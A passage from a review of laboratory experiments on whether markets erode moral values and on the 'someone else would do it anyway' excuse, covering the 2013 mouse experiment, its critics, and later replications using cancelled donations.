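# Experiments on moral erosion in markets and the excuse that someone else would do it anyway

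## The excuse and how experiments test it

People who profit from something harmful often defend themselves by saying that if they did not do it, someone else would. Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016 both made this argument about the British arms trade, saying that if the government shut down the country's defence industry, another supplier would step in. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) gives a more ordinary example, in which a passenger who worries about the climate books a cheap flight anyway, reasoning that somebody else would take the seat and total emissions would stay the same. Economists call this reasoning the replacement excuse, or the replacement logic.

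The excuse is part of an older argument about whether commerce makes people better or worse. Montesquieu and Hume thought that trade built trust among strangers, while a tradition going back to Marx holds that markets promote unethical conduct. Since 2013, economists have tested parts of this argument in laboratory experiments where participants can earn money by letting harm come to a third party. A third party is someone who is affected by the decision but has no say in it, such as a patient waiting for an operation.

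The experiments test whether trading makes people accept more harm than they would when deciding alone, and whether people accept more harm when they are replaceable, so that refusing would change nothing. These questions are easy to confuse because competition makes people replaceable. As Bartling and Özdemir (2023) point out in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, a competitor may conclude the deal that a conscientious trader turned down. But people can trade without being replaceable, as when two people bargain in private and either can stop the deal. A member of a large committee may be entirely replaceable without trading anything.

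### A simple decision rule

A person is pivotal if refusing would prevent the harm. Since people rarely know what others will do, being pivotal is usually a matter of probability, and a simple rule shows what follows from that. Suppose someone can earn a sum m by doing something that contributes to a harm. She accepts if

m > k + p × h

Here k is the cost to her of taking part, whatever the outcome; h is the cost to her of the harm happening; and p is her estimate of the chance that refusing prevents the harm. Both costs are measured in money. The rule is a simplification, but it separates the cost of taking part from the cost of the harm, which people tend to mix when they talk about conscience.

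Let m = 10, k = 4 and h = 12. If she is certainly pivotal (p = 1), her reluctance to accept is 4 + 12 = 16, so she refuses the 10. If she thinks there is one chance in four that refusing would help (p = 0.25), her reluctance is 4 + 0.25 × 12 = 7, so she takes the money. She switches at p = 0.5. A person with k = 11 refuses the 10 at any p, even zero, because his reluctance to take part is enough on its own to outweigh the money.

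So the excuse bears only on p × h. It moves people who care about outcomes, whom philosophers call consequentialists, but not people who refuse to take part in the harm. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) also consider followers of Kant's categorical imperative, who choose as if everyone else would make the same choice. The excuse fails for them because the imagined competitor would refuse too, which amounts to fixing p at 1 in the rule.

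The right-hand side of the rule is the person's moral cost, the least money she must receive to accept causing a given harm. Experimenters measure it by the reservation price, the lowest payment at which a participant accepts the harm. Moral erosion is a fall in people's willingness to give up money to prevent harm, compared with when they decide alone. In the example, the moral cost drops from 16 to 7 while k and h stay the same. An experimenter who saw only the reservation price would record erosion but could not tell whether the participant cared less or merely believed she made less difference. To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to vary p or at least ask participants what they believe about it.

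Norms can affect both p and k. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, distinguish injunctive norms, which concern what one ought to do, from descriptive norms, which concern what people regularly do. A belief that most sellers sell is a descriptive norm and lowers p, while a shared view that selling is wrong is an injunctive norm and plausibly raises k. But someone who sees everyone selling may also come to feel that selling is less wrong, which would lower k as well as p.

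The rule also leaves out a much stronger version of the excuse, in which the replacement would do more damage. Dewatripont and Tirole remark that losing market share is not much of a moral defence by itself, but the phrase "someone else will" suggests that the other party behaves badly. In their model, a firm that thinks its rivals are worse than itself has an ethical reason to take customers from them, and may cut corners to do it. This version makes taking part good rather than merely harmless and, unlike the plain excuse, requires a comparison with the rival.

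### How the excuse can make itself true

The value of p depends on what other people do, and they may be reasoning in the same way. Suppose two people both have k = 4 and h = 12. Each can earn 10 by accepting, and one acceptance is enough to cause the harm. If each expects the other to refuse, each is pivotal, faces a cost of 16 and refuses. If each expects the other to accept, neither is pivotal, so each faces a cost of 4 and accepts. In both cases, their expectations turn out to be correct.

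In the bad case, both can truthfully say that the other would have done it anyway. But each ends up with 10 − 4 − 12 = −6, which is worse by their own standards than the zero they would have got if both had refused. The excuse can therefore be true of everyone in a group even when the harm was avoidable.

Dewatripont and Tirole give a market version. Two firms sell the same product at a regulated price, and customers prefer the less ethical variety, as some patients prefer a doctor who prescribes opioids freely. While both firms keep high standards, they share the customers equally. A firm that lowers its standard takes the whole market and gains half of the market's total margin, so it resists if it values keeping the market clean at least that much. Low standards at both firms are also stable, however much the firms care, because a firm that raised its standard alone would lose every customer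 to its rival, and those customers would still get the low-standard product.

An excuse also does not have to be true to have an effect. In the model in *Narratives, Imperatives and Moral Reasoning*, a story only has to be minimally plausible to let someone act immorally and keep a positive self-image. A person who wants the money has a motive to underestimate p.

### Two theories of competition

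In a 2007 working paper and a 2009 article, the economist Joel Sobel examined how people who care about others trade in competitive markets. In a large market, a single trader who holds back does not change the price and barely changes what others buy and sell. Under fairly general conditions, traders who care about others therefore behave just as selfish traders would. In the terms of the rule, p is close to zero, and if k is also zero, any gain is enough reason to trade. Selfish-looking trade is thus poor evidence that the traders are selfish, though the result may not be good for people outside the market. Ziegler and colleagues later found about as much trade as selfish traders would produce in a laboratory market where every trader was replaceable.

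Dewatripont and Tirole reach a conclusion that sounds like the opposite: intense competition need not crowd out ethics that are concerned with consequences. Dewatripont and Tirole published the final version of this "irrelevance result" in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024. In their model each firm chooses a price and also a moral standard, a, for how it produces or sells. It settles on the standard at which

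α W′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

W is the benefit to society per unit sold, α is the weight the firm gives that benefit relative to profit, c is the cost of making a unit, and φ is how much a higher standard puts customers off, measured in money. If customers like high standards, φ falls as the standard a rises. Primes denote the change caused by a small rise in a.

The condition comes from considering a firm that raises its standard slightly. Each unit now costs c′ more to make, and the firm must cut its price by φ′ to keep the customers who dislike the change. It therefore keeps all its customers at an expense of c′ + φ′ per unit, in return for a gain that it values at α W′ per unit. The number of customers multiplies both the expense and the gain, so it cancels out, and the intensity of competition drops out with it. The economic reason is that fiercer competition lets a firm win more customers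 by cutting corners, but also squeezes margins, so each customer won is worth less. Under the model's assumptions, these two effects cancel exactly.

The two theories are compatible because they model different choices. Sobel's trader can trade or hold back, and if the trader holds back, someone else can trade instead. The firm in Dewatripont and Tirole's model can behave better without losing its customers to a rival, by serving them more cleanly and charging them less, so it remains pivotal over the harm its own output causes.

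That escape requires a price that can change. The result also requires that moral concern and the cost of higher standards grow in proportion to the quantity sold. Dewatripont and Tirole find that more competition erodes morals when a regulator fixes the price and customers like the corner-cutting, but improves them when customers reward good conduct. Scrupulous firms may also be unable to cut their prices far enough, since they cannot sell below cost. When firms differ in their scruples, very intense competition pulls them all towards the standard of the least ethical for-profit firm. This last exception seems large, since people who say "someone else will" usually have a less scrupulous competitor in mind.

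Many experiments offer a fixed payment for accepting the harm. Dewatripont and Tirole treat one such experiment as a case of fixed stakes, in which their theory allows erosion. Finding erosion under fixed stakes therefore does not refute the irrelevance result. Nor does the result rule out erosion in real situations where the reward for going ahead stays the same however many rivals compete for it.

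### The experimental tools

The harm in these experiments is real. In the best-known study, from 2013, participants decided whether a mouse would die. Most later researchers have used cancelled donations, which other laboratories can copy more easily. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) set aside 60 Swiss francs for an operation on a leprosy patient in India, and withheld the money if participants chose to be paid themselves. The researchers ultimately donated 10,860 francs, enough for 181 operations. Ziegler and colleagues cancelled donations to UNICEF for measles vaccines. Some participants may regard withholding a benefit from a stranger as less serious than inflicting an injury, so researchers need to check that people see a moral issue in cancelling a donation at all.

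Experimenters use a price list to find the reservation price of someone who decides alone. In Bartling and colleagues' version, the participant sees all 21 ways to divide 20 francs, in whole francs, between herself and a passive partner. For each, she says whether she would take the money and let the donation lapse. The computer then picks one of the 21 at random and the experimenters carry out her answer to it, which gives her a reason to answer each as if it were the only one. If she refuses 11 francs or less and accepts 12 or more, her reservation price is 12. If she refuses every division, it is above 20.

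Experiments on trade usually use the continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers post offers at any moment and anyone can accept an offer from the other side. Kanitsar (2023), in *Putting Morals into Economics*, traces its use in experiments to a 1962 study by Vernon Smith that tested theories of competitive prices. The goods are normally fictitious. The experimenter tells each buyer what a unit is worth to her, and the buyer earns the difference between that value and the price she pays.

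Bartling and colleagues reduced the auction to two people who have three minutes to agree on how to divide 20 francs. Each can post a demand and afterwards can only lower it. Suppose one demands 13 francs and the other 12, which adds up to too much for a deal. If the first lowers the demand to 10 and the second accepts, both receive 10 francs and the patient loses the donation. If time runs out, neither earns anything extra and the donation goes ahead. Either person can prevent the harm by refusing to deal, so this kind of auction tests the effect of trading but barely tests the effect of being replaceable.

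The auction also measures reservation prices less exactly than the list. A trader who accepts 10 francs might have settled for 6, so her recorded price is only an upper bound. Taken alone, this makes traders look more scrupulous than they are and makes erosion harder to detect. Bartling and colleagues counted the participants who would accept 10 francs or less, to allow comparison with the 2013 study, which used a cut-off of 10 euros. They also counted those who would accept any amount on offer, because that figure is not distorted when a trader gets more than her true minimum.

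People asked for their moral opinion may give an answer that makes them look good, so Krupka and Weber measure norms by paying respondents to match the answers of others. This gives respondents a reason to report what they think people in general would say. They read about a choice and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Bartling and colleagues applied a five-point version to their own design and paid 10 francs for naming the most common answer. Of 62 respondents, 61 expected most others to call it inappropriate to take 20 francs at the patient's expense, and 32 of them chose the harshest rating. When Ziegler and colleagues asked about taking €1 for oneself in place of a €1.50 donation to UNICEF, 841 of 1,022 participants rated it inappropriate.

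A matching game has many possible solutions, so respondents could in principle agree on an answer for reasons unrelated to morals. There is fairly good evidence, though, that they draw on a shared norm. Krupka and Weber used one group's ratings to predict how a separate group would divide money with a stranger, and found that people would give up roughly $5 to act appropriately. That figure held fairly steady across several experiments. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2014) collected ratings from people who gave money, people who received it and people with no stake, and found that the ratings hardly differed. The method does not show whether respondents privately share the norm they report.

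Measuring norms and conduct separately also lets researchers study norm compliance, or how closely behaviour follows the injunctive norm. If trade increases while the ratings stay the same, people are doing more of what they still believe others condemn. Ziegler and colleagues argue that this would strengthen the case for regulating a market, since even the traders consider their own behaviour inappropriate.

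## The mouse experiment of 2013

In May 2012, the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech ran the experiment that began this line of research, with 787 participants in Bonn. They published it in *Science* in 2013 as "Morals and Markets". The third party was a laboratory mouse. Many more people let a mouse die for 10 euros or less when they traded than when they decided alone, and Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Their critics have mostly accepted the results but disputed this interpretation. Breyer and Weimann (2014) even drew the opposite conclusion in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*.

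### The mice and the choices

Laboratories that breed mice for genetic research inevitably get some animals with the wrong combination of genes. They normally kill these surplus mice because keeping them is expensive. Falk and Szech used such mice, bought every one that a participant saved, and paid for its care until it died naturally. Many hundreds were saved, according to a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013). Deckers, Falk and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Homo Moralis* (2021) and report that participants learned only afterwards that all these mice would have died without the experiment. While deciding, participants had every reason to think that taking the money would cause a death. If they had known about the mice's fate, some might have seen taking the money as merely declining to rescue an animal.

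Falk and Szech wrote in the instructions that "the life of a mouse is entrusted to your care", as quoted in Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013). They described the mouse as young and healthy, with about two years to live, and showed participants a 30-second video of the gassing. People deciding alone then chose between two trivia quizzes. If they chose Quiz A, the mouse lived and they received only the 20 euros that everyone got for taking part. If they chose Quiz B, they received another 10 euros and the mouse died.

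In the two-person market, a buyer and a seller with a mouse had three minutes to agree on a price. If they made a deal, the seller received the price, the buyer received 20 euros minus the price, and the mouse was killed. If they didn't, the mouse lived and neither earned anything from the market. The larger market had seven buyers and nine sellers, each seller with a mouse, and everyone could see prices and completed deals as they traded. Both markets ran for ten rounds, and the experimenters then carried out the results of one round drawn at random.

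Falk and Szech then compared the shares of people who accepted a mouse's death for 10 euros or less. For the markets, they counted only sellers and used the lowest price each had accepted over the ten rounds.

| Setting | People counted | Decisions | Accepted €10 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, single offer of €10 | 124 | one | 46.0% (57) |
| Alone, price list from €2.50 to €50 | 96 | one list of 20 prices | about 43% |
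| Two-person market | 36 sellers | ten rounds | 72.2% (26) |
| Larger market | 54 sellers | ten rounds | 75.9% (41) |

The price list served as a control for the single offer, and the two gave nearly the same result. It also shows how much more money people deciding alone required than sellers did. According to *Markets Tempt*, a personal web page that reproduces a passage of the article, 27.1% of people refused even 50 euros. About 73% of people deciding alone would therefore accept 50 euros or less, which is close to the share of sellers who accepted 10 euros or less.

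In the two-person market, 22.2% of people never traded, and in the larger market 24.1% never did. Falk and Szech speculated that people who refused every offer were following a rule, in the manner of Kant, who held that some things have a dignity above all price. In the decision rule given earlier, these are people whose k, the cost of taking part, exceeds any sum on offer. Their share was similar in all three settings, so trading seems mainly to have lowered the sum accepted by people who were already willing to let a mouse die for money. That inference is tentative, since the settings involved different people and the markets never offered anyone more than 20 euros.

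It is debatable whether killing a mouse for money is a moral matter. Several readers of the Econlib article replied that mice are pests, and Breyer and Weimann complained that nobody had asked participants beforehand whether they thought killing mice was wrong. But Falk and Szech assigned people to the settings at random, so indifference to mice should raise the killing rate in every setting without creating a gap between them. There is also evidence that the choice has a moral element. In an earlier version of the reanalysis, Deckers, Falk and colleagues (2016) found that agreeable people were less willing to kill, and people with a cold, manipulative outlook were more willing. Whether people owned a pet, had worked with laboratory animals or had more money to spend made no significant difference.

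In the reanalysis, Deckers and colleagues also examined whether markets affect only certain kinds of people. Men were 13 percentage points more likely than women to accept the mouse's death, and vegetarians and religious people were less likely to accept it, but trading raised acceptance in essentially every group. The effect was weaker only among people with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. Deckers and colleagues suggest that these people better understand how a market influences them, but did not test this.

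### Falling prices and a harmless good

Pairs in the two-person market nearly always settled on 10 euros. In the larger market the average price was only about 5 euros, according to the news report *Of mice and markets* (2013), and it fell over the rounds. Falk and Szech interpreted this decline as a further sign of moral decay, since seeing low prices on the screen might make asking for little seem acceptable. Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2019), in *Where to look for the morals in markets?*, doubt this interpretation because sellers outnumbered buyers, which can lower prices by itself.

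Falk and Szech also repeated the comparison with a shopping coupon in place of the mouse, so anyone who took the money lost only the coupon. Draxler (2013) reports in *Markets Make Us Less Moral* that sellers in the market gave up their coupons about as often as people deciding alone, and that coupon prices stayed flat. Szech's explanation was that nobody needs to share guilt or find an excuse when giving up a good with no moral weight.

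The coupon comparison is among the better parts of the study. If haggling made people careless about what they gave up, or if a market made them feel obliged to trade, they should have given up more coupons too, but they did not. The change in the mouse market therefore seems to have involved moral restraint. The comparison cannot show what weakened that restraint, because the mouse market differed from the solitary choice in much more than the presence of trade.

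### Shared guilt, example and replacement

Falk and Szech gave their explanations in *Science* in August 2013, in reply to a critical letter, *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets* (Luetge and Rusch, 2013). Since a trade takes at least two people, each can feel that the other shares the guilt. Traders also see others buying and selling, and may conclude that it is normal. In a market with many traders, they can also use the excuse that someone else would make the trade anyway. In their article, they also suggested that haggling draws attention away from the mouse and towards the money.

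In the decision rule, shared guilt lowers k, the example of others can lower k or p, and the replacement excuse affects only p.

The excuse that someone else would do it anyway was barely available in the two-person market, since either trader could save the mouse by refusing. Yet 72.2% of sellers there made a deal at 10 euros or less, so the excuse cannot explain most of the rise from 46%. In the larger market, where the excuse was available, the share was less than four percentage points higher. With only 36 sellers in the two-person market and 54 in the larger one, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

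The excuse may have had an effect that this measure misses. About a quarter of sellers never traded, which left the share little room to rise. A seller who would have held out for 10 euros in a pair but took 5 in the larger market also counts the same in both. Lower prices could reflect the excuse, but could equally reflect the example of other sellers or competition for buyers.

The excuse was also much better for sellers than for buyers. A seller who refused to trade was certain to save his own mouse. He could say that his refusal changed nothing only if he cared about the total number of deaths and his buyer would have found another seller. That was plausible, since there were two more sellers than buyers. But if one of the seven buyers withdrew, at most six mice could die. Falk and Szech reported the sellers' decisions, so their results cover the side of the market where the excuse was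 closer to true.

The other explanations are harder to separate. Anyone who receives an offer for a mouse learns that at least one other person finds the deal acceptable, so even trading in pairs combines shared guilt with social example and the distraction of bargaining. One piece of evidence favours shared guilt. Falk and Szech asked participants who had agreed to a killing to rate their bad conscience on a seven-point scale, and traders in pairs reported significantly less of it than people who had decided alone, according to a passage quoted by Lifehacker Australia. One might have expected the reverse, because the market drew in people who would probably have refused on their own and who presumably had stronger scruples. However, seeing a partner's willingness or getting used to the decision could also have eased the traders' consciences.

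The experiment never varied p alone. Falk and Szech did this in later work, where groups voted on whether mice would live.

### Whether bargaining is a market

Breyer and Weimann's most striking objection is about which setting should be called a market. Most consumers do not bargain. Someone choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate sees the two prices and decides whether the fairer bar is worth the extra money. The person deciding alone about a mouse faced the same kind of choice, since she could save it at a fixed price of 10 euros. Two people haggling over how to divide 20 euros are more like a union and an employer. On this reading, the individual decision was the market, and people behaved better there than when they bargained.

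Falk and Szech (2015), in *Institutions and morals*, replied that a supermarket price carries social information because it emerges from the dealings of many firms and customers, whereas the 10 euros came from the experimenters. People who filled in the price list stated their own price instead of taking one, and they behaved almost identically. Falk and Szech added that economists have used the double auction in hundreds of studies and that it reliably produces competitive outcomes, even with very few traders.

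Breyer and Weimann have a good case against the two-person market, because real buyers and sellers rarely know exactly how much they have to divide and can usually trade with someone else instead. Their case is weaker against the larger market, which they mostly do not discuss. It had seven buyers and nine sellers competing at visible prices, which is close to what economists usually mean by a market, and its result was almost the same as in the two-person market.

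Their reversal is also hard to reconcile with another of their complaints, that the settings differ in too many ways for clear conclusions. If that is right, the data cannot show either that markets protect morals or that they damage them. The abstract of the published version, *Of morals, markets and mice* (Breyer and Weimann, 2015), is more careful and qualifies the opposite reading with "if anything".

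### Counting people or counting mice

Breyer and Weimann would also judge each setting by the share of mice that died, since that is what matters to the third party. In the two-person market 47.7% of the mice died, compared with 45.9% when people decided alone, so by that measure trading in pairs did almost no extra harm.

Falk and Szech answered that both people in a pair must be willing to trade. If traders had been as scrupulous as people deciding alone, and always split the money equally, only 0.459 × 0.459 = 21.1% of pairs would have traded. Breyer and Weimann call this calculation wrong because the split need not be equal, so a person who would settle for 4 euros can trade with one who insists on 15.

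They are right about that, but the price list suggests it does not rescue their conclusion. Take the case most favourable to them. Suppose that the 43% who accepted 10 euros or less would all have done so for almost nothing, and that the further 30% who accepted 50 euros or less would all have settled for slightly under 20. A deal is then possible when both partners come from the first group, or when one comes from each:

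0.43² + 2 × 0.43 × 0.30 ≈ 0.44

Even under these extreme assumptions, only about 44% of pairs could have traded, and a realistic figure would be well below that. The traders in fact killed 47.7% of the mice. The samples are small, but it looks as though traders were more willing to kill, and that the mice were protected because either partner could block the deal.

In the larger market, Falk and Szech report an average of 4.9 deals out of a possible seven. They conclude that 70% of the mice that could have died did, significantly more than the 46% when people decided alone. But there were nine sellers, each with a mouse, so about 54% of all the mice died, which is much closer to 46%. Falk and Szech warn that death counts depend on details such as the number of possible trading partners. That is a good reason to measure people's morals by their willingness, but it also means that a rise in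 willingness does not translate directly into a rise in harm.

### What "erode" implies

Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) objected that the word "erode" suggests a lasting change in how people think or act. The experiment cannot show one, because it compared different people in different settings and did not follow any of them afterwards. Econlib questioned the baseline, arguing that the same numbers could be described as showing that a private offer of money improves morals, and that only a prior suspicion of markets makes this description sound absurd. This is a fair comment on wording, but the difference between the settings remains.

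Econlib also argued that sharing guilt is a general human habit, found even among scientists who kill mice. Falk and Szech largely agree. In their reply in *Science*, they write that shared guilt and the sense of making no difference may matter in many settings outside markets, including group decisions. If so, the experiment is better evidence about features that markets often have than about markets as such.

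In their letter to *Science*, Luetge and Rusch asked which alternative to markets would cause less moral erosion. They also pointed out that competition can improve conduct, for example when firms that discriminate against some customers earn less. Falk and Szech replied that they had studied harm to outsiders, whereas customers take part in the market, and that they had deliberately left out regulation to draw more general conclusions. Their reply addresses the discrimination example but doesn't identify a better alternative to markets. A person deciding alone about a mouse is a useful benchmark for individual scruples, but can't replace a market as a way of distributing goods. In their original article, Falk and Szech conceded that command economies do not generally place a higher value on moral outcomes.

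### Framing, and how much changed at once

Small differences in presentation could also have affected participants' choices. Breyer and Weimann note that Falk and Szech called the two bargainers "seller" and "buyer" even though their roles were symmetrical. Bartling and colleagues add that people deciding alone chose right after watching the video, while traders first played a practice round, which gave the video's shock time to fade. Another critique, *Morals and Markets: A Response*, suggests that participants may have responded to cues from the experimenters.

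The video and the talk of a life in one's care would have encouraged mercy, while the invitation to trade would have encouraged trading. The coupon comparison suggests that the invitation alone did little, but calling people buyers and sellers may still have had an effect by making a mouse seem like merchandise, which a coupon already is. Bartling and colleagues later dropped the labels and the quizzes and evened out the delay, and still found a similar gap between a single private decision and ten rounds of trading, so these details probably explain little of it.

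Falk and Szech think framing may even have hidden part of the effect, because people deciding alone were also offered money, which could have made the killing seem more legitimate. That is possible, but the experiment had no treatment without money. They argue that it could not have had one, because anyone can claim to be moral when it means giving up nothing.

Breyer and Weimann's most damaging objection is that the individual choice and the markets differed in too many ways at once. In the individual choice, one person decided whether to take a fixed 10 euros, and payment was certain. In the markets, at least two people negotiated over 20 euros, and each round had only a one-in-ten chance of counting. A seller who refused to trade also cost his partner money, so sellers who traded might have done so out of kindness to their partners rather than indifference to the mouse.

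Falk and Szech had a good answer about the random draw. The price list also paid out only one randomly drawn decision out of twenty, yet people filling it in were no more willing to kill. Falk and Szech had also run a control with two participants. But Bartling and colleagues point out that neither this control nor the price list kept the sum of money, the number of people and the range of choices all constant at once.

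Their broader defence was that institutions differ in many ways and can be compared as wholes. A car and a bicycle don't need the same number of wheels for us to test which is faster. This argument is sound for differences that are part of trading itself, such as having a partner and negotiating a price. It does not cover the number of decisions, because people can also trade just once or decide alone ten times.

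## Replications: the market or the repetition?

The mouse experiment compared one private decision with ten rounds of trading. Bartling and colleagues repeated that comparison in Zurich and added the two missing combinations, a single round of trading and ten private decisions. In every group, taking the money meant that a leprosy patient in India lost a 60-franc operation. The researchers concluded in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2023 that repetition rather than the market had weakened people's morals.

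Of the study's 666 participants, 404 made the decisions, 200 were passive partners and 62 only rated how appropriate it was to take the money. The passive partners earned a share when someone deciding alone took the money, which kept the sum of money and the number of people the same in every group. If markets weaken moral restraint partly because traders don't want to disappoint a partner, people deciding alone had some of that motive too. Its influence was probably weak, since people who decided once in Zurich accepted 10 francs or less slightly less often than those in Bonn had accepted 10 euros, although the harms were different.

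### Four groups instead of two

The table gives the shares who accepted 10 francs or less, and the shares who accepted any amount up to the full 20. For people who chose ten times, these two columns use the lowest price each person accepted or asked for in any round, as Falk and Szech did. The last column uses the median of each person's ten prices.

| Group | Deciders | 10 francs or less | 20 francs or less | 10 francs or less, by median |
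|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, once | 102 | 41.2% | 61.8% | – |
| Market, once | 98 | 41.8% | 56.1% | – |
| Alone, ten times | 98 | 69.4% | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Market, ten times | 106 | 74.5% | 84.9% | 56.6% |

Comparing the first row with the last reproduces the Bonn result. Acceptance rises from 41.2% to 74.5%, a gap of 33 percentage points, where Falk and Szech found 26. But the two rows differ both in whether people traded and in how many times they chose. Among people who chose once, trading made a difference of less than one point. Among those who chose ten times, the difference was five points, which could easily be due to chance. Repetition raised acceptance by 28 points among people deciding alone and by 33 points among traders.

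The one-time traders are the most informative group. They bargained with a partner, shared responsibility for the outcome and could see that the partner was willing to trade. Falk and Szech had given all three as reasons why markets erode morals. If those reasons were right, some erosion should have appeared after a single trade, but none did.

The result has no bearing on the replacement excuse, however, since every decider in all four groups could save the operation by refusing.

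### The lowest of ten prices

Part of the effect of repetition comes from the way both research teams counted. Someone who refuses 10 francs in nine rounds and accepts it in one has a lowest price of 10, and so counts the same as someone who accepts it every time. A person who decides once has no such opportunity to slip. Suppose a participant is torn and has a one-in-four chance of accepting on any occasion. If she decides once, she has a 25% chance of being among the acceptors. If she decides ten times, the chance that she accepts at least once is

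1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

Her scruples are the same in both cases.

The median is much less open to this problem, and on that measure the two repeated groups are almost identical, at 57.1% and 56.6%. Both are still above the roughly 41% among people who chose once, but the evidence for an effect of repetition is weaker on this measure. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time in each setting, and Bartling and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a change in only one direction.

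Their figures also allow a rough calculation of how much of the rise is real. Of the 98 people who decided alone ten times, 41 were willing to accept 10 francs or less in every round, 27 in some rounds and 30 in none. The medians imply that 15 of those 27 accepted in at least half of the rounds, so in the average round between 51% and 62% of the group would have accepted 10 francs or less. That is 10 to 21 points more than among people who decided once. The difference is 28 points when each person's lowest price is used, so this counting method accounts for at least a quarter of the apparent effect and perhaps two thirds of it.

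The same problem affects the mouse experiment, since Falk and Szech compared the lowest of ten prices with a single decision. This mismatch can't explain their whole result, because traders in pairs also let more mice die than would be expected from the decisions people made alone, and the number of deaths doesn't depend on anyone's lowest price. But those traders had also played ten rounds, so the deaths don't separate the effect of the market from the effect of repetition either.

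### Why ten rounds might matter

The data do not fit the idea that people become hardened by making the same choice repeatedly. Bartling and colleagues found that acceptance stayed roughly level over the ten rounds, both with and without trading, and that the two groups did not differ significantly in any round. *Market Design and Moral Behavior* (Kirchler, Huber and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar experiment in Innsbruck. Participants filled in a price list ten times, with a donation for measles vaccine at stake, and the basic version showed no trend.

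If acceptance was higher under repetition but did not climb, the difference must have been there from the start. Bartling and colleagues tentatively suggest moral licensing, in which people treat a good deed as permission for a later bad one, and also mention moral cleansing, in which people make up for a bad deed with a good one. A participant who let the donation go ahead in one round may feel entitled to take the money in the next. She may also take it early on because she expects to behave better later. Only this expectation could explain higher acceptance in the first round, when nobody had yet let a donation go ahead.

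To support this account, Bartling and colleagues separated people whose reservation price stayed the same over the ten rounds from those whose price changed. Of the 41 with a constant price, 41.5% accepted 10 francs or less, almost the same share as among people who decided once. Of the 57 whose price varied, 89.5% accepted that amount in the round where their price was lowest, and 42.1% did in the round where it was highest. Bartling and colleagues infer that these people kept to their usual standard in at least one round and relaxed it in others.

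The match is less persuasive than it looks. The highest of ten prices overstates a person's scruples for the same reason the lowest understates them, so there is no particular reason to treat it as her true standard. Participants may also have been spreading their choices. Only one round in ten would count, so someone who was torn could take the money in four rounds and give both herself and the patient a reasonable chance of benefiting. Someone who decides once cannot compromise this way. Bartling and colleagues say they designed the experiment to check the earlier result, not to find out how repetition works, and they do not regard their explanation as conclusive.

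### Falling prices without falling morals

Falk and Szech's second piece of evidence was that the price of a mouse fell over the rounds in their larger market. Sutter and colleagues tested whether the falling price indicates moral decay by running 64 markets in Innsbruck with 640 participants. Buyers and sellers divided 21.40 euros in each trade. In half the markets a trade had no other consequence, and in the other half it cancelled a donation of the same size to UNICEF for measles vaccine. Some markets had six sellers and four buyers, some had the reverse, and some had five of each.

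Prices depended on the relative numbers of buyers and sellers. With six sellers, the average price fell by about 50 cents a round even when trading harmed nobody. It fell only about half as fast when trading cancelled donations, though it should have fallen faster if the decline reflected decaying morals. With six buyers, prices rose over the rounds with or without harm. With equal numbers, they stayed close to an even split. The larger mouse market also had more sellers than buyers, so its prices would probably have fallen even without moral erosion.

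When Falk and Szech replaced the mice with shopping coupons in Bonn, prices stayed flat, probably because sellers had no reason to accept less than a coupon was worth to them. The sellers in Innsbruck gave up nothing of their own, so competition could push their prices much lower.

Moral concern reduced the amount of trade. With five buyers and five sellers, participants made nearly 98% of the possible trades when these were harmless and 67% when they cancelled donations. The drop was smaller with unequal numbers, and with six buyers participants still made 93% of the possible trades that cancelled donations. Sutter and colleagues think this is because one trader's refusal more often prevents a trade when the two sides are equal. If there are six sellers and four buyers, a seller who refuses to trade leaves five others to supply the four buyers.

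Each person who refused to trade on the side of the market with fewer traders reduced the number of trades by about 1.1 per round. On the crowded side, the reduction was about 0.1, too small to distinguish from zero, but refusals there moved the price about 1.60 euros closer to an even split. A seller who refused to trade in a crowded market therefore saved hardly any donations, and helped the other sellers get a better price for cancelling them.

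The amount of trade is therefore also an imperfect measure of morals. Trade on the crowded side could be high because people use the replacement excuse, or because willing traders take the place of unwilling ones. Sutter and colleagues did not include people deciding alone, so their experiment can show that traders have moral concerns but not whether trading weakens them.

### Warnings, exposure and punishment

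Kirchler and colleagues (*Management Science*, 2016) tried to improve moral conduct by changing one feature of the market at a time. Their 739 participants either chose alone from a price list or traded in markets with six sellers and four buyers, in both cases for ten rounds.

Falk and Szech had suggested that haggling draws attention away from the harm. To counter this distraction, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières gave some participants a ten-minute talk about measles. In another set of markets, whenever someone made or accepted an offer, a message reminded them that a trade would cancel the donation and asked whether they wanted to continue. Neither the talk nor the message had a detectable effect. Participants made between 82% and 84% of the possible trades in the ordinary markets and in both of these versions.

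Kirchler and colleagues removed anonymity by showing participants what the person at each seat had done and later calling everyone to the front in seat order to collect their pay. This led people who chose alone to demand almost 2 euros more before they would take the money, but it did not change how traders behaved. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a trader can always blame the partner who agreed to the deal or may take comfort from seeing others trade.

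Only the threat of punishment worked in both settings. Observers could spend up to 3 euros per round on fining a participant, who lost three times the amount spent. Trade fell to 69% of what was possible. It was already lower in the first round, before any observer had fined anyone, and the fines that followed were modest, with people who had traded losing an average of 1.61 euros per round.

The failures in the market should be interpreted with some caution because these markets had two surplus sellers. If the doctor's talk had persuaded two of the six sellers to stop trading, the other four could still have served every buyer, so the amount of trade, which was the main measure, might not have changed. Kirchler and colleagues also decline to compare their markets directly with the individual choices because the two differ in many ways, including feedback and speed.

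### Adding the features of a market one at a time

In *Social Responsibility in Market Interaction*, Irlenbusch and Saxler (2015) built a market up in steps. They ran the experiment in Cologne in October 2013 with 248 participants in pairs. If a pair took the money, a child in another city lost one day's warm school meal, which would have cost 5.20 euros. Participants went through 13 offers, rising from nothing to 30 euros for each partner, only once, so repetition could not explain any difference between the groups.

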